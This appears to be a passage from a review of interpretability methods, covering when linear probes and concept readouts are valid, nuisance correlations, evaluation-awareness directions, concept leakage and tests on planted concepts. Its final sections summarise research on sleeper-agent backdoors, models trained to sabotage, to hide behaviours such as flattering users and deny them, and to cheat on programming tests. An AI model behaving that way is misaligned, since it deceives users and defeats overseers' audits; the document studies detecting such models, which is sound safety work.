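A more accurate readout is not necessarily purer. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) gives a short proof. Let T be 1 for examples that have the target concept and 0 for the rest, and let N be 1 for examples that have the nuisance and 0 for the rest. The proof compares two scores.

| T | N | First score: T | Second score: T + N/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
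| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both scores rank every example with the concept above every example without it, so both have an AUROC of 1. But if N changes and T does not, the first score stays the same and the second changes by 0.5. The same holds for any weight on N between 0 and 1.

A simple model explains how a readout could end up with such a mixture. Let each activation be Tu + Nv plus noise, where u and v are directions of length 1, and let N agree with T in a fraction ρ of the labelled examples of each class. The difference between the two class averages, a common choice of readout, is then on average

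u + (2ρ − 1)v

The readout's direction is u when ρ = 0.5 and u + 0.8v when ρ = 0.9. In the second case, if u and v are at right angles, changing N alone moves the score by 0.8 times the gap between the classes. Klein measured about 0.75 in artificial data of this kind. The formula doesn't depend on the number of labels, so collecting more from the same source gives a more precise estimate of the same mixture of u and v.

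### Changing only the nuisance

Klein measured the effect on real text with two language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. For each of four pairs of target and nuisance, Klein fitted 70 linear readouts on 2,000 texts in which the nuisance agreed with the target 90% of the time. The readouts differed in layer and fitting method. To change only the nuisance in the test texts, Klein used human rewrites of the restaurant reviews and had a language model edit the other texts. Klein kept only the rewrites and edits that both that model and a larger Qwen model accepted.

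The table gives the average shift in the score as a fraction of the gap between the two classes. It covers only readouts that were statistically equivalent to the most accurate one, with AUROCs within 0.01 of it.

| Target | Nuisance | Shift, Qwen | Shift, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of a restaurant's service | Opinion of its food | 0.54–0.83 | 0.25–0.63 |
| Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 0.09–0.42 | 0.11–0.33 |
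| Negative product review | Writing in the first person | 0.11–0.22 | 0.06–0.25 |
| Negative product review | Words such as "not" | 0.03–0.12 | 0.02–0.11 |

For one Qwen readout, rewriting only the remarks about food moved the "service" score 83% of the way to the other class. As a placebo, swapping neutral words for synonyms typically moved scores by 0.01 to 0.06. The judges accepted only 86 of the 210 restaurant edits, but the shifts were larger on the full set, so the filtering did not create the effect.

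The most accurate readouts also responded fully to changes in the opinion of the service, however sensitive they were to food. Checking only that a readout follows edits to the target will therefore not reveal its sensitivity to food.

The comparison between the two nuisances in product reviews is the best evidence that the labelled examples were responsible. In ordinary reviews, negative opinions correlate with words like "not" but are unrelated to first-person writing. Yet when Klein chose training texts in which first-person writing correlated with negative opinions, the readouts relied on it at least as much as on negation.

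With ρ = 0.5, the average shift for the best readouts fell to within 0.08 of zero in three of the four settings. On restaurants, it fell to between 0.02 and 0.28 for Qwen. Some sensitivity remained because the directions for service and food overlap, with a cosine of 0.65 to 0.83. In the simple model, a balanced readout along u still moves when N changes unless u and v are at right angles. Shifts in opposite directions can also cancel out in an average. On the balanced restaurant data, the typical absolute shift was 0.25 for Qwen, although the typical average shift was 0.07.

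### Detecting a nuisance without edits

Editing is laborious, so Klein also tested two diagnostics that need only labels for the nuisance. "Leak" keeps the target fixed and measures how well the score still separates the two values of the nuisance:

Leak = ½ Σₜ |AUROC for N among examples with T = t − 0.5|

It is 0 for the first score in the proof and 0.5, the maximum, for the second. "Conflict" is the AUROC for the target on examples where target and nuisance disagree. A readout that relies heavily on the nuisance will put many of these examples in the wrong order. Conflict would miss the mixture in the proof, because half of N is not enough to reverse the order, but real scores are noisy and smaller weights can show up. A score of −N would also get a perfect Conflict AUROC, so Klein treats Conflict as a stress test.

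When Klein chose readouts by Conflict instead of accuracy, the shift for Qwen fell from 0.69 to 0.54 on restaurants and from 0.22 to 0.13 on occupations. AUROC fell by at most 0.012 on average. Including readouts with the nuisance directions removed reduced the shifts to 0.34 and 0.03. Choosing by the smallest Leak was less reliable and made readouts more sensitive to negation.

Labeling is the larger burden. Klein's development sets had up to 1,000 texts, each labeled for both target and nuisance. With six positives and six negatives, Conflict has a standard error of about 0.17 for an uninformative score. Leak takes absolute values, so chance can only raise it. With 24 examples, six for each combination of T and N, a score unrelated to the nuisance would have an average Leak of about 0.14. Neither diagnostic can detect a modest dependence when the only labels are the 24 used for fitting.

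### The wording of the examples

Researchers who study language models often write the labelled examples themselves, and their wording can be a nuisance variable. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, examined readouts for "evaluation awareness", a model's sense that someone is testing it. The usual readout is the average activation on prompts that announce a test minus the average on prompts that describe ordinary use. Noël wrote six framings of each kind, which make 36 pairs, and used the same tasks with every pair. Noël then scored each readout by how far its AUROC was from 0.5, at the best layer, on 400 other items.

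The next table shows three of the pairs. All three use the same evaluation framing, in which human supervisors watch a trial, and differ only in how they describe ordinary use.

| Framing of ordinary use | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with log of model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent partway through a live task | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| A service answering an application | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
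| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher who wrote the first framing would report that larger models are more aware of being tested, while one who wrote the third would report the opposite. Of the 36 pairs, 21 gave a positive correlation and 15 a negative one. Correlations over four models are fragile, and in the third row the smallest model produces the whole trend. But chance in the choice of scoring items does not fully explain the slopes, since slopes from separate halves of the items correlated at 0.78.

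Each framing pair's direction looked very stable, since a single task recovered it with a cosine of 0.99. But directions from different framing pairs had an average cosine of only 0.37. Someone who checked the readout on new tasks would conclude that one labelled example is enough, even though those tasks only test the same wording again. Stability across examples is evidence of the right concept only if the examples differ in everything except the concept. On another group's examples, which varied more in surface form, one item recovered the direction with a cosine of 0.14.

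Noël estimates that 27% of the variance in the directions is common to all framings, 40% is specific to the evaluation framing, and 32% is specific to the framing of ordinary use. If so, two directions that share neither framing should have a cosine of about 0.27, and a direction from a single pair of framings should have a cosine of about 0.52 with the common part. Averaging the directions from three pairs with no framing in common would raise the latter to 0.73, and averaging nine would raise it to 0.88, if the framing-specific parts are independent. The common part may still not be the concept, because one author may phrase all the framings in similar ways.

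The problem remains even when prompts are closely matched. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) built its direction from 16 pairs of prompts matched in style, length and topic, and calls it unlikely that the direction captures unrelated features. Such matching removes many irrelevant differences, but Noël's results still depended on the framing even though the paired prompts had identical task text. Text unrelated to the concept can also change the direction. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) placed control prompts before factual statements, with the same length as an instruction to judge truth. Truth directions still emerged, but in most layers they had low cosine similarity to those found without a prompt.

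### Directions with the content removed

Noël's scoring items labelled as tests were synthetic multiple-choice questions, and the others were real requests from users. A classifier that only counted words separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.993, so any direction sensitive to format could score well.

To measure how much of a score needs no concept at all, Noël used a content-free control, adapting the shuffled-label idea to directions that nobody fits on the scoring items. Suppose the direction comes from n pairs of prompts, with activations aᵢ and bᵢ. The control is

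d = (1/n) Σᵢ sᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ)

where each sᵢ is +1 or −1 at random. With every sᵢ equal to +1, this is the real direction. Random signs largely cancel what the pairs have in common and leave the prompts, layers and scoring rule unchanged. On a published set of 204 pairs, the control directions reached 70% to 116% of the published scores, and beat them in two of eight comparisons. This does not show that the models lack a concept of being tested, only that these scores are weak evidence for one.

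The control can fail when the pairs are too alike. If every pair has nearly the same difference, flipping signs changes the length of the total but leaves it pointing along the original direction or directly against it, unless the signs cancel exactly. Noël's score is the same for a direction and its opposite, so the "content-free" version would do about as well as the real one. The published pairs varied enough to avoid this, but three pairs with one fixed wording would not vary enough, and three signs can never cancel. A safer control for such a test contrasts two framings that both describe ordinary use, such as the live task and the private chat. That difference contains no announcement of a test, so its score must come from something else.

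*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) separated format from purpose directly. An ordinary probe learned to distinguish benchmark questions from casual user requests in Llama-3.1-8B. Devbunova then had another language model rewrite user requests as benchmark questions, and trained a second probe on data where both classes contained both formats.

| Prompts classified as evaluation (%) | Ordinary probe | Probe trained on the mixture |
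|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8 | 98.5 |
| Conversational test items | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Casual user requests | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| User requests rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5 | 7.2 |

The ordinary probe was clearly detecting format. The second column is less conclusive, because the training and test prompts came from the same sources. The conversational test items all came from one dataset and the user requests from another, so the second probe may have learned to tell the datasets apart.

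*Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) recommends removing the part of the activations that format can predict and probing what is left. It warns that if the format features include the source dataset, they can explain nearly all the variance, and removing what they predict can remove genuine information too. If format and concept always occur together in the labels, no statistical correction can separate them.

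### Concept scores that carry the answer

Labels can also shape the features. A concept bottleneck model first predicts a list of named concepts, such as "curved beak", and then uses only those predictions to answer the main question, such as the bird's species. The predictions may contain information about the answer that the true concepts do not, which researchers call leakage. Accurate answers therefore do not necessarily show that the concepts were informative.

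Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, tested an extreme case in which the task was to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. The two concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5". They removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so the correct value of both concepts was always "no" and could not help distinguish odd from even. A second network given only the predicted probabilities of the two concepts should have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

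The first network had learned neither concept and had never seen the odd-or-even labels, but its outputs still varied with the main differences in the digits' shapes. Similarly, if the activity of the "head" latent in the animal network helps a few-label readout identify species, this may be because the activity varies with fur, size or pose.

Rounding concept scores to yes or no removes most of this variation. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) treats yes-or-no models as free of leakage by construction, provided that the concept predictor is trained separately from the task. Mahinpei and colleagues are less confident, because they found that a modest number of random yes-or-no concepts can together capture a good deal of information about the data. Both can be right, since a hundred binary scores may together identify an image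 even if each one carries little information about it.

Parisini and colleagues measure leakage for each concept by comparing its predicted values ĉ with its true values c:

leakage = max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y))

Here y is the final answer, I is mutual information and H(y) is the uncertainty about the answer. The researchers illustrate the need for such a measure with two models that both had perfect accuracy on the concepts and the task. When they replaced the predicted concepts with the true ones, one model performed just as well, while the other ended up 67 points below a predictor trained on true concepts. Across eight datasets, the leakage measure correlated with such losses, with coefficients from 0.49 to 0.84.

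Other measures work on the whole set of concepts. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) compares classifiers trained on predicted and on true concepts, and gives the example of a model that encodes a basketball team's name in its score for "young". *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) proposes another information-based measure, tested mainly on synthetic data. The test in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) is easier to adapt to a few-label study. It shuffles the concept labels among images, retrains the model, and counts any accuracy above chance as leakage.

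Low leakage doesn't show that a model's concepts work as intended. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), one design scored 0.0017 on the measure from Parisini and colleagues, compared with 0.1084 for the leakiest design, but only because it predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) found almost no leakage in yes-or-no models, which were 96% accurate on concepts for birds. But one standard method of tracing the evidence for a concept placed only 34% to 38% of it inside the correct body part. Another method placed 65% to 68% there, so the figures depend heavily on the method used.

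### When the head stands in for the tail

The bird photographs in these studies come from CUB200, the collection Zhang's team used for its head-finding tests. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the problem to CUB200's labels. Most researchers give every photograph of a species the same concept labels, even if the bird's legs or tail are out of view. These labels agree with the annotations of individual photographs only 82% of the time. A model can therefore reach perfect concept accuracy by recognising the species and looking up its list of concepts.

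The annotations of individual photographs contain much less information about species. The best classifier trained on them identified 37.5% of test birds, whereas standard concept bottleneck models exceed 70%. Only one person labelled each photograph, so the annotations are noisy and 37.5% is not a strict upper limit. But a gap this large still needs an explanation.

To find out what the concept scores respond to, Saralajew and colleagues built a model that computes each score from a single small patch. They checked whether the highest-scoring patch was near the part of the bird the concept describes. With species-wide labels, it was for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts, because the model often used the head to predict what the body looked like. With labels for individual photographs, the figures were 59% and 46%. The network and the list of concepts were the same in both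 cases, so the change came from the labels.

If the labels in a few-label test record only whether a photograph contains a concept, a readout can succeed by detecting something else that appears with it. For example, if every labelled heron has a grey wing, a readout for "grey wing" can succeed by finding heron heads. Boxes drawn on individual photographs avoid this particular error because they mark where the part is.

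Some researchers think leakage is not always a fault. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that restricting a model to its listed concepts can make it much less accurate. Saralajew and colleagues accept that some leakage can be harmless, or even necessary when the list of concepts is incomplete, but they want researchers to identify the source of the extra accuracy before crediting the concepts. Even useful leakage weakens the evidence from a few-label test meant to validate a feature.

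### The choice of collection

The choice of labelled dataset determines which irrelevant features appear alongside a concept. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) applied the same methods to the same scene classifier using two sets of labelled photographs, ADE20k and Pascal, and fitted vectors for 32 concepts on each. The vectors detected their concepts well, with an average AUROC above 0.85, but the two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08.

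A low cosine between two readouts doesn't prove that they behave differently. If two units always have the same activity, one readout can use only the first and the other only the second, and they will give identical answers even though their cosine is 0. Applying each readout to the other collection's photographs would be a better test.

Ramaswamy and colleagues named 123 units using ADE20k and again using Pascal, and 60 received very different names. For example, one unit was named "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. The names differ perhaps partly because the collections contain different things. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal photographs but only 0.5% of those in ADE20k. Ramaswamy and colleagues advise choosing a collection similar to the network's training data. This makes the names more relevant to the network's usual inputs but leaves any correlations in those inputs intact.

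Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, tested how accurate a readout can be when it relies on such correlations. For each of 148 kinds of object, they trained a probe on 50 photographs with the object and 50 without. They then collected photographs that the probe wrongly classified as containing the object, and trained a second probe to distinguish these from other photographs without it. None of the second probe's training photographs contained the object, but on average such probes detected it with 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the ordinary ones.

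They conclude that much of an ordinary probe's success comes from correlated features. The result is suggestive, but the first probe had been trained on photographs of horses and was used to choose the second probe's examples, so that choice could have passed on some information about horses. The average cosine of 0.62 between the two probes' directions may partly reflect this. A cleaner test would train the second probe on photographs that a person had picked because they showed stables and fences.

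### Checks for a handful of labels

The simplest precaution is to choose labelled examples in which the obvious nuisances are uncorrelated with the target. For the head-finder, four patches are enough to balance one nuisance, the background, if a head and a wing are each shown once against sky and once against grass. Eight examples can balance the target against up to six nuisances at once, and twelve against up to ten, if the researcher uses an orthogonal array. In this design, every combination of the target with any one nuisance appears equally often. A feature for some combination of nuisances could still match the labels, and so could a nuisance that nobody thought of.

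Balanced labels don't guarantee a pure readout, as the restaurant reviews showed, so the test photographs need checking too. If 90% of heads are against the sky, a readout that finds all of those heads and no others will still find 90% of heads. Reporting the score separately for the other 10% exposes the failure. *Benchmarking Spurious Bias in Few-Shot Image Classifiers* (2024) similarly looks at a classifier's accuracy on its worst class, since an average can hide a large weakness.

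Researchers can reduce the number of new labels they need by editing photographs that are already labeled. For example, they can replace the sky behind a heron with reeds and leave the head where it is, so the original box around the head still applies. If the readout's score for the head drops much more than it does after a placebo edit, such as a similar change to a distant part of the sky, the readout depends on the background. Twenty edited photographs can be enough to reveal a large effect, although someone should check that the edits look natural and have not changed the head.

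Repeated tests are more informative if the new labels differ in more than the choice of example. For a language model, this means writing several framings independently and scoring each one separately. For photographs, it means using other species, places and photographers. Splitting 24 labels into three separately designed sets of eight will make each readout less accurate than one set of 24, but it can reveal that the results depend on the design, which a single set would hide.

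A readout fitted on one collection of photographs should also be tested on another, where the nuisances are likely to differ. SAE probes often lose more accuracy than ordinary linear probes under such shifts, so comparing features on a single collection can favour the wrong one. If the score falls, the new photographs may simply be harder. Fitting a second readout on the new collection helps to check this. If the second readout finds heads easily and the first does not, the information is accessible in the new photographs, and the first readout probably learned something narrower than "head" from its labels.

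## Tests on models whose concepts are known

Researchers could measure how reliable a few-label test is by running it on networks whose concepts they already know. They would count how often the test passes when the network has the concept and how often it passes when the network doesn't. The second figure is b, the chance of passing if the claim is false, which ordinary controls can only estimate indirectly.

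Suppose a researcher builds 20 networks that have the concept of a head and 20 that don't, and the head-finder passes on 18 of the first group and 3 of the second. A pass is then six times as likely when the network has the concept, so it should raise the probability that the concept is present from 50% to 86%. But with only 20 networks in each group, the 95% confidence intervals run from 68% to 99% for the first pass rate and from 3% to 38% for the second. At the least favourable ends of those intervals, a pass would raise the probability from 50% to only 64%.

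The hard part is building networks that lack the concept. An untrained network is an easy case because it has learned nothing. A harder case is a network trained on the same photographs for a task in which heads don't help. This network may still make heads easy to decode, so if it passes the test, that would be a false alarm for the claim that the network uses the concept, but not for the claim that the concept is accessible.

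Researchers rarely count results for both models that have a planted trait and models that lack it. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) did so on a small scale in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, which tested whether Anthropic's audits would catch a model trained to sabotage the company. A person working with an automated agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the two harmless models, but five models are too few to establish much. An audit that caught only 37% of saboteurs would still catch all three about 5% of the time, and one that flagged 78% of harmless models would still clear both about 5% of the time.

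Knowing the right answer also shows how high a score could have been. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained small networks to combine the results of several studies, a task for which the best possible estimates can be calculated. When the data changed, a probe's R² for one hidden quantity fell from 0.64 to 0.40, as if the network had lost track of it. Garg compared each score with a floor, which is what simple inputs already predict, and a ceiling, which is the most that anyone could predict from the full input:

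share recovered = (R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The ceiling fell from 0.82 to 0.47, and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. The share recovered went from 0.78 to 0.82, so the data had become less informative but the network was no worse.

### What a model assumes when labels are few

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) changed the few-label test by training the whole network on a small dataset instead of fitting a readout to a frozen one. They then looked at what the network predicted for inputs the dataset didn't label. Many rules can fit a few labels, so the rule a network learns shows what it tends to assume. They call this tendency the network's inductive bias, and the test an inductive-bias probe.

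In the board game Othello, for example, different orders of moves can lead to the same board, so a network that represents the state of the board should treat those orders alike.

1. Train a network on records of games to predict the next move.
2. Give every board a random label, 0 or 1, and pick 100 game openings with their boards' labels.
3. Train a copy of the network on these 100 examples, and record its predictions for other openings.
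4. Repeat with 100 different datasets, starting from the original network each time.

The labels are arbitrary, so accuracy on any one dataset matters little. What counts is which openings get the same prediction, dataset after dataset. Vafa and colleagues use two measures:

R-IB = P(same prediction | same board)

D-IB = 1 − P(same prediction | different boards)

R-IB and D-IB are both rescaled so that 1 is ideal and 0 is uninformative. A network that always predicts 1 would get a perfect score on R-IB and 0 on D-IB, so neither measure is enough by itself.

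### Planets without Newton

Vafa and colleagues' best-known experiment used planetary orbits. They trained a transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems until it predicted positions with an R² above 0.9999. In Newtonian mechanics, a planet's future motion depends on its state, which consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The researchers made 100 small datasets whose labels were simple functions of that state, adapted the transformer to each, and compared the resulting networks with an "oracle" that received the true state as input. The networks often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in similar states.

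They also trained the network to predict the gravitational force on each planet in our solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the points. It predicted the force poorly at the other points, while an oracle that averaged the two most similar known states did well. They also used a program to search for a formula that fit the network's predictions on a larger collection of solar systems. The true law is F ∝ m₁m₂/r², but the program found a different wrong formula for each of five samples, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)). It recovered the true law every time when given the oracle's predictions.

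The strange formulas are weaker evidence than the poor predictions, because a formula search can return nonsense when predictions are merely inaccurate. The oracle shows only that the search works on good predictions. A better control would add random errors to the true forces until they were as inaccurate as the network's predictions, then run the search on these altered forces.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced the failure to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin a vector unrelated to the others, so the network had to learn from scratch that neighbouring bins were close together. It learned this only roughly. The best linear readout of position from those vectors had an R² of 0.86, which is too imprecise to calculate distances and therefore forces.

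Liu and colleagues trained new networks on continuous coordinates and added some noise to make long predictions stable. They then varied how many past positions a network could use.

| Past positions visible | R² for force | R² for the shape of the orbit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

When the network is given a long history of positions, it seems to fit an ellipse to the orbit and continue the curve, as Kepler did, but with only two positions it has to compute the motion from one moment to the next, as Newton did. The ellipse-fitting networks also predicted more accurately, so accuracy did not favor computing forces.

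This changes what the original failure means, because a network that fails a test for force may have a good concept of something else. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that their method can only test a candidate that the researcher names. But the reply by Liu and colleagues doesn't overturn their result. It used simpler orbits and measured success with linear probes. These show that force can be decoded from the network, but not that the network would rely on it when learning a new task. Force in their data depends only on the planet's current position, so it might also be fairly easy to decode from an untrained network. Running the inductive-bias probe on the two-position network would be more conclusive.

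### Othello and a correlation with the wrong sign

Networks trained on Othello had been the standard example of models with a decodable representation of the world. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes earlier work in which linear probes recovered the board from a network trained only on moves, and changing the activations along the probes' directions changed the moves it predicted. *MetaOthello* (2026) calls the finding robust across designs and training methods, but *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) cites an analysis that found the representation fragmented.

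Vafa and colleagues tested five network designs, each with and without training on Othello games. After training, nearly all of the networks' top predictions were legal moves. The last column of the table gives accuracy at judging which colour has more pieces, a separate task that depends only on the board. Each cell shows the score without game training, then with it.

| Design | R-IB | D-IB | Accuracy on "more pieces" (%) |
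|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.23 → 0.63 | 0.99 → 0.80 | 75.5 → 79.2 |
| LSTM | 0.44 → 0.56 | 0.68 → 0.61 | 78.6 → 90.1 |
| Transformer | 0.71 → 0.70 | 0.84 → 0.62 | 75.4 → 95.6 |
| Mamba | 0.30 → 0.68 | 0.93 → 0.73 | 81.6 → 93.7 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.47 → 0.65 | 0.90 → 0.69 | 82.1 → 97.0 |

They conclude that the networks don't use the board as an inductive bias on new tasks. Training the transformer on games left its R-IB unchanged and made its D-IB worse, but raised its accuracy on the piece-counting task by 20 points. Game training improved all five designs on all three board tasks tested, so it taught the networks something useful about the board that these two measures don't capture well.

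Vafa and colleagues report that the measures predict success on the board tasks. They combine the measures into one ratio, R-IB / (1 − D-IB), and give its correlations with accuracy as 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96, leaving out the signs. Recalculating from their published scores gives the same magnitudes to within 0.01, but all three correlations are negative. Networks with a higher ratio, which should mean a better grasp of the board, tended to be less accurate. Much of the negative correlation comes from the untrained RNN, whose ratio of about 23 is far above the others. Still, the correlations don't support the claim that a better inductive bias, by this measure, helps with new tasks.

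The scores also depend on how many labeled examples the network gets. With 10 examples, the trained transformer had an R-IB of 0.86 and a D-IB of 0.36. With 500, they were 0.58 and 0.85. A network that has barely begun to learn gives nearly every input the same label. This raises R-IB because inputs with the same board get the same label, and lowers D-IB because inputs with different boards do too.

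Vafa and colleagues suggest that if the networks don't extrapolate from the board, they may instead group together boards with the same legal moves, since predicting moves requires nothing more. The transformer's D-IB was lower for different boards that shared their legal moves (0.46) than for those that didn't (0.63). But its overall D-IB was also almost exactly 0.63, so boards with the same legal moves must have made up only a tiny share of the pairs. The transformer does group boards this way, but that explains very little of its low overall score.

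### Separate features, shared effects

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, asked whether interpretability methods can separate several known concepts at once. They generated about 380,000 sentences from a grammar that set each one's voice (active or passive), tense (past or present), sentiment, and subject area (such as science or fantasy). They ran the sentences through the language models Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B and compared linear probes with several kinds of SAE.

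Probes recovered the concepts best, usually by a wide margin. Their scores dropped only when two concepts had a correlation of more than 0.5 in the training sentences. In Klein's main experiments, the nuisance and the target had a correlation of 0.8. Among the SAEs, a design trained on the differences between pairs of sentences generally did best.

Most SAE latents responded to only one of the four concepts, as their designers hope. But each concept was spread over many latents, and a readout generally stopped improving only after it included about ten. A few-label test that picks a single latent may therefore do worse than the dictionary allows, even if that latent captures a real part of the concept.

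Mueller and colleagues then tested whether latents that respond to separate concepts can also control them separately. They set the best latent for one concept to five times its highest normal activity, and used probes on the model's last layer to measure how much each concept changed. Selectivity, in their sense, compares the effect on the target with the effects on everything else:

selectivity = |change in the target| / Σ |changes in values of the other concepts|

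Average selectivity, the change in the target value divided by the summed changes in the seven to nine other values, ranged from 0.25 to 0.84. A latent that moved every value equally would score between 0.11 and 0.14, so the latents did affect their targets most. But at 0.25, the other values still moved about half as much as the target on average. Although the values could be decoded separately, steering one also moved the others.

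The latents hardly interacted, however. When Mueller and colleagues steered two at once, the result was almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, with an R² of at least 0.98. This is compatible with poor selectivity, because effects can add up even when each latent changes more than one concept. For example, if one latent raises "positive" by 2 and "past tense" by 1, and another raises "positive" by 1 and "past tense" by 2, steering both raises each concept by 3.

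Two choices may have made steering look worse than it is. Steering used five times the normal maximum, which is a large change, and it used the latent that best detects a concept in the input, which may not be the one that controls the concept in the output. Mueller and colleagues mention earlier evidence that these are mostly different latents.

### Circuits and behaviours planted on purpose

In the experiments on orbits, Othello and sentences, researchers know the right answer for every input, but they don't know which concepts the network has. Calibration requires knowing that, so researchers have to build the concept into the network themselves.

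The most exact way to know a model's concepts is to write the network as a program. A compiler called Tracr turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, so every component has a known function. These weights look unlike those that ordinary training produces, so InterpBench, a collection of test networks, trains new transformers to carry out the same steps with more natural weights, while penalising contributions from components outside the intended circuit. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) uses 84 such circuits, with 163 components whose roles are known. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) explains that these networks are needed because there is no established way to obtain a provably correct circuit for real-world transformers.

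These circuits would work well for calibrating a few-label test, because a researcher could compile one network that computes a given variable and another that solves a different task on the same inputs. But they perform small, well-defined tasks, and they contain nothing like a concept as loose as "head".

Larger models need a different approach. Researchers train a behaviour into an existing language model and see whether others can find it. In 2024, Anthropic tried something close to a few-label test on "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. The researchers fitted a linear detector to generic pairs of exchanges, such as a question about whether the model was doing something dangerous, answered "yes" in one exchange and "no" in the other. The pairs contained no information about the trigger or the misbehaviour, yet the detector predicted misbehaviour with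 an AUROC above 0.99. Anthropic attributes this to the models representing their upcoming misbehaviour unusually prominently, possibly because of how they were trained.

Finding a hidden behaviour without knowing what to look for is harder. In one exercise from 2025, three of four teams discovered a model's hidden objective. Later that year, Bricken and colleagues made such exercises repeatable by replacing the human teams with an AI agent. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) extended this approach to a much wider range of models. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests, and not to admit it. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses per attempt, and the attempt succeeded if any of them was right.

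The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone. The best tool, in which a helper model writes many varied openings for the target to continue, raised this to 58.0% without using the target's internals. SAEs helped little overall, but they did help in some cases. For a model biased against AI regulation, they raised the agent's successes from 1 in 16 to 8 in 16, though two tools that don't use the model's internals reached 15 in 16.

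These results reflect the quality of the whole investigation more than the quality of the features. In a model that cheated on programming tests, the SAE showed latents for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent failed to follow up on them. A few-label test would avoid this problem because the researcher names the concept beforehand.

AuditBench's success rates also cover only models that have the behaviour the agent is trying to find. An agent gets ten guesses, so it has many chances to name a common fault, and the success rate doesn't show how often it would name the same fault in a model that lacked it. Scoring each set of guesses against the other models' behaviours would give an estimate of this false-positive rate.

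Even when a behaviour has been planted deliberately, researchers need to check that the model shows it. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of the smaller AuditBench models, requiring each to show its behaviour on more than half of the relevant prompts and clearly more often than the original model. Only seven passed. Suppose that seven of every 13 models in a collection really have their planted behaviour, and that a test detects 90% of real cases and gives false alarms in 20% of the others. The test will report the behaviour in 58% of the models, and a researcher who trusted the labels would mistake that figure for its detection rate.

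### From planted concepts to learned ones

Some researchers expect planted behaviours to be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training changes a small, readable part of a model's activations, while a fault that emerges in ordinary training might be more spread out. *Pando* (2026), which plants simple decision rules in language models, therefore concludes that methods struggling even in this favourable setting are unlikely to solve the harder problem.

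There is good evidence that how a quirk is planted matters. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless quirks in small language models using seven training methods, such as showing the model examples of the quirk or documents describing it. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. They then looked for the quirks with an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

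| How the model acquired the quirk | Quirk identified (%) |
|---|---|
| All directly trained models, average | 41.1 |
| Quirk mixed into the model's original training on preferences | 10.8 |
| Learned by imitating another model that had the quirk | 16.3 |

The second row is probably the closest to how a model would pick up a quirk naturally, and is among the hardest to read. Szablewski and colleagues also checked for false alarms by scoring the answers for one quirk against the others, and found very few, so the low figures do not include many lucky guesses. But the ranking of training methods varied by quirk and by model, so no single correction would turn a success rate on planted quirks into one for natural concepts.

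Planting a concept can also make it harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found that planting often damages a model's general abilities. They retrained 80 of Pando's models by a gentler method and tried the interpretability tools again. The logit lens, which translates activations into the words they favour, improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. In a second collection of 19 models, its success correlated at 0.76 with scores on a test of general knowledge.

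This weakens Pando's argument from failure, because a tool that fails on a damaged model might do better on an undamaged one. Wang and colleagues' evidence is a correlation, and it was clear for the logit lens but not for every tool. Still, it means planted concepts don't give a reliable bound in either direction. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also calls it unclear whether gains measured on planted behaviours carry over to natural ones.

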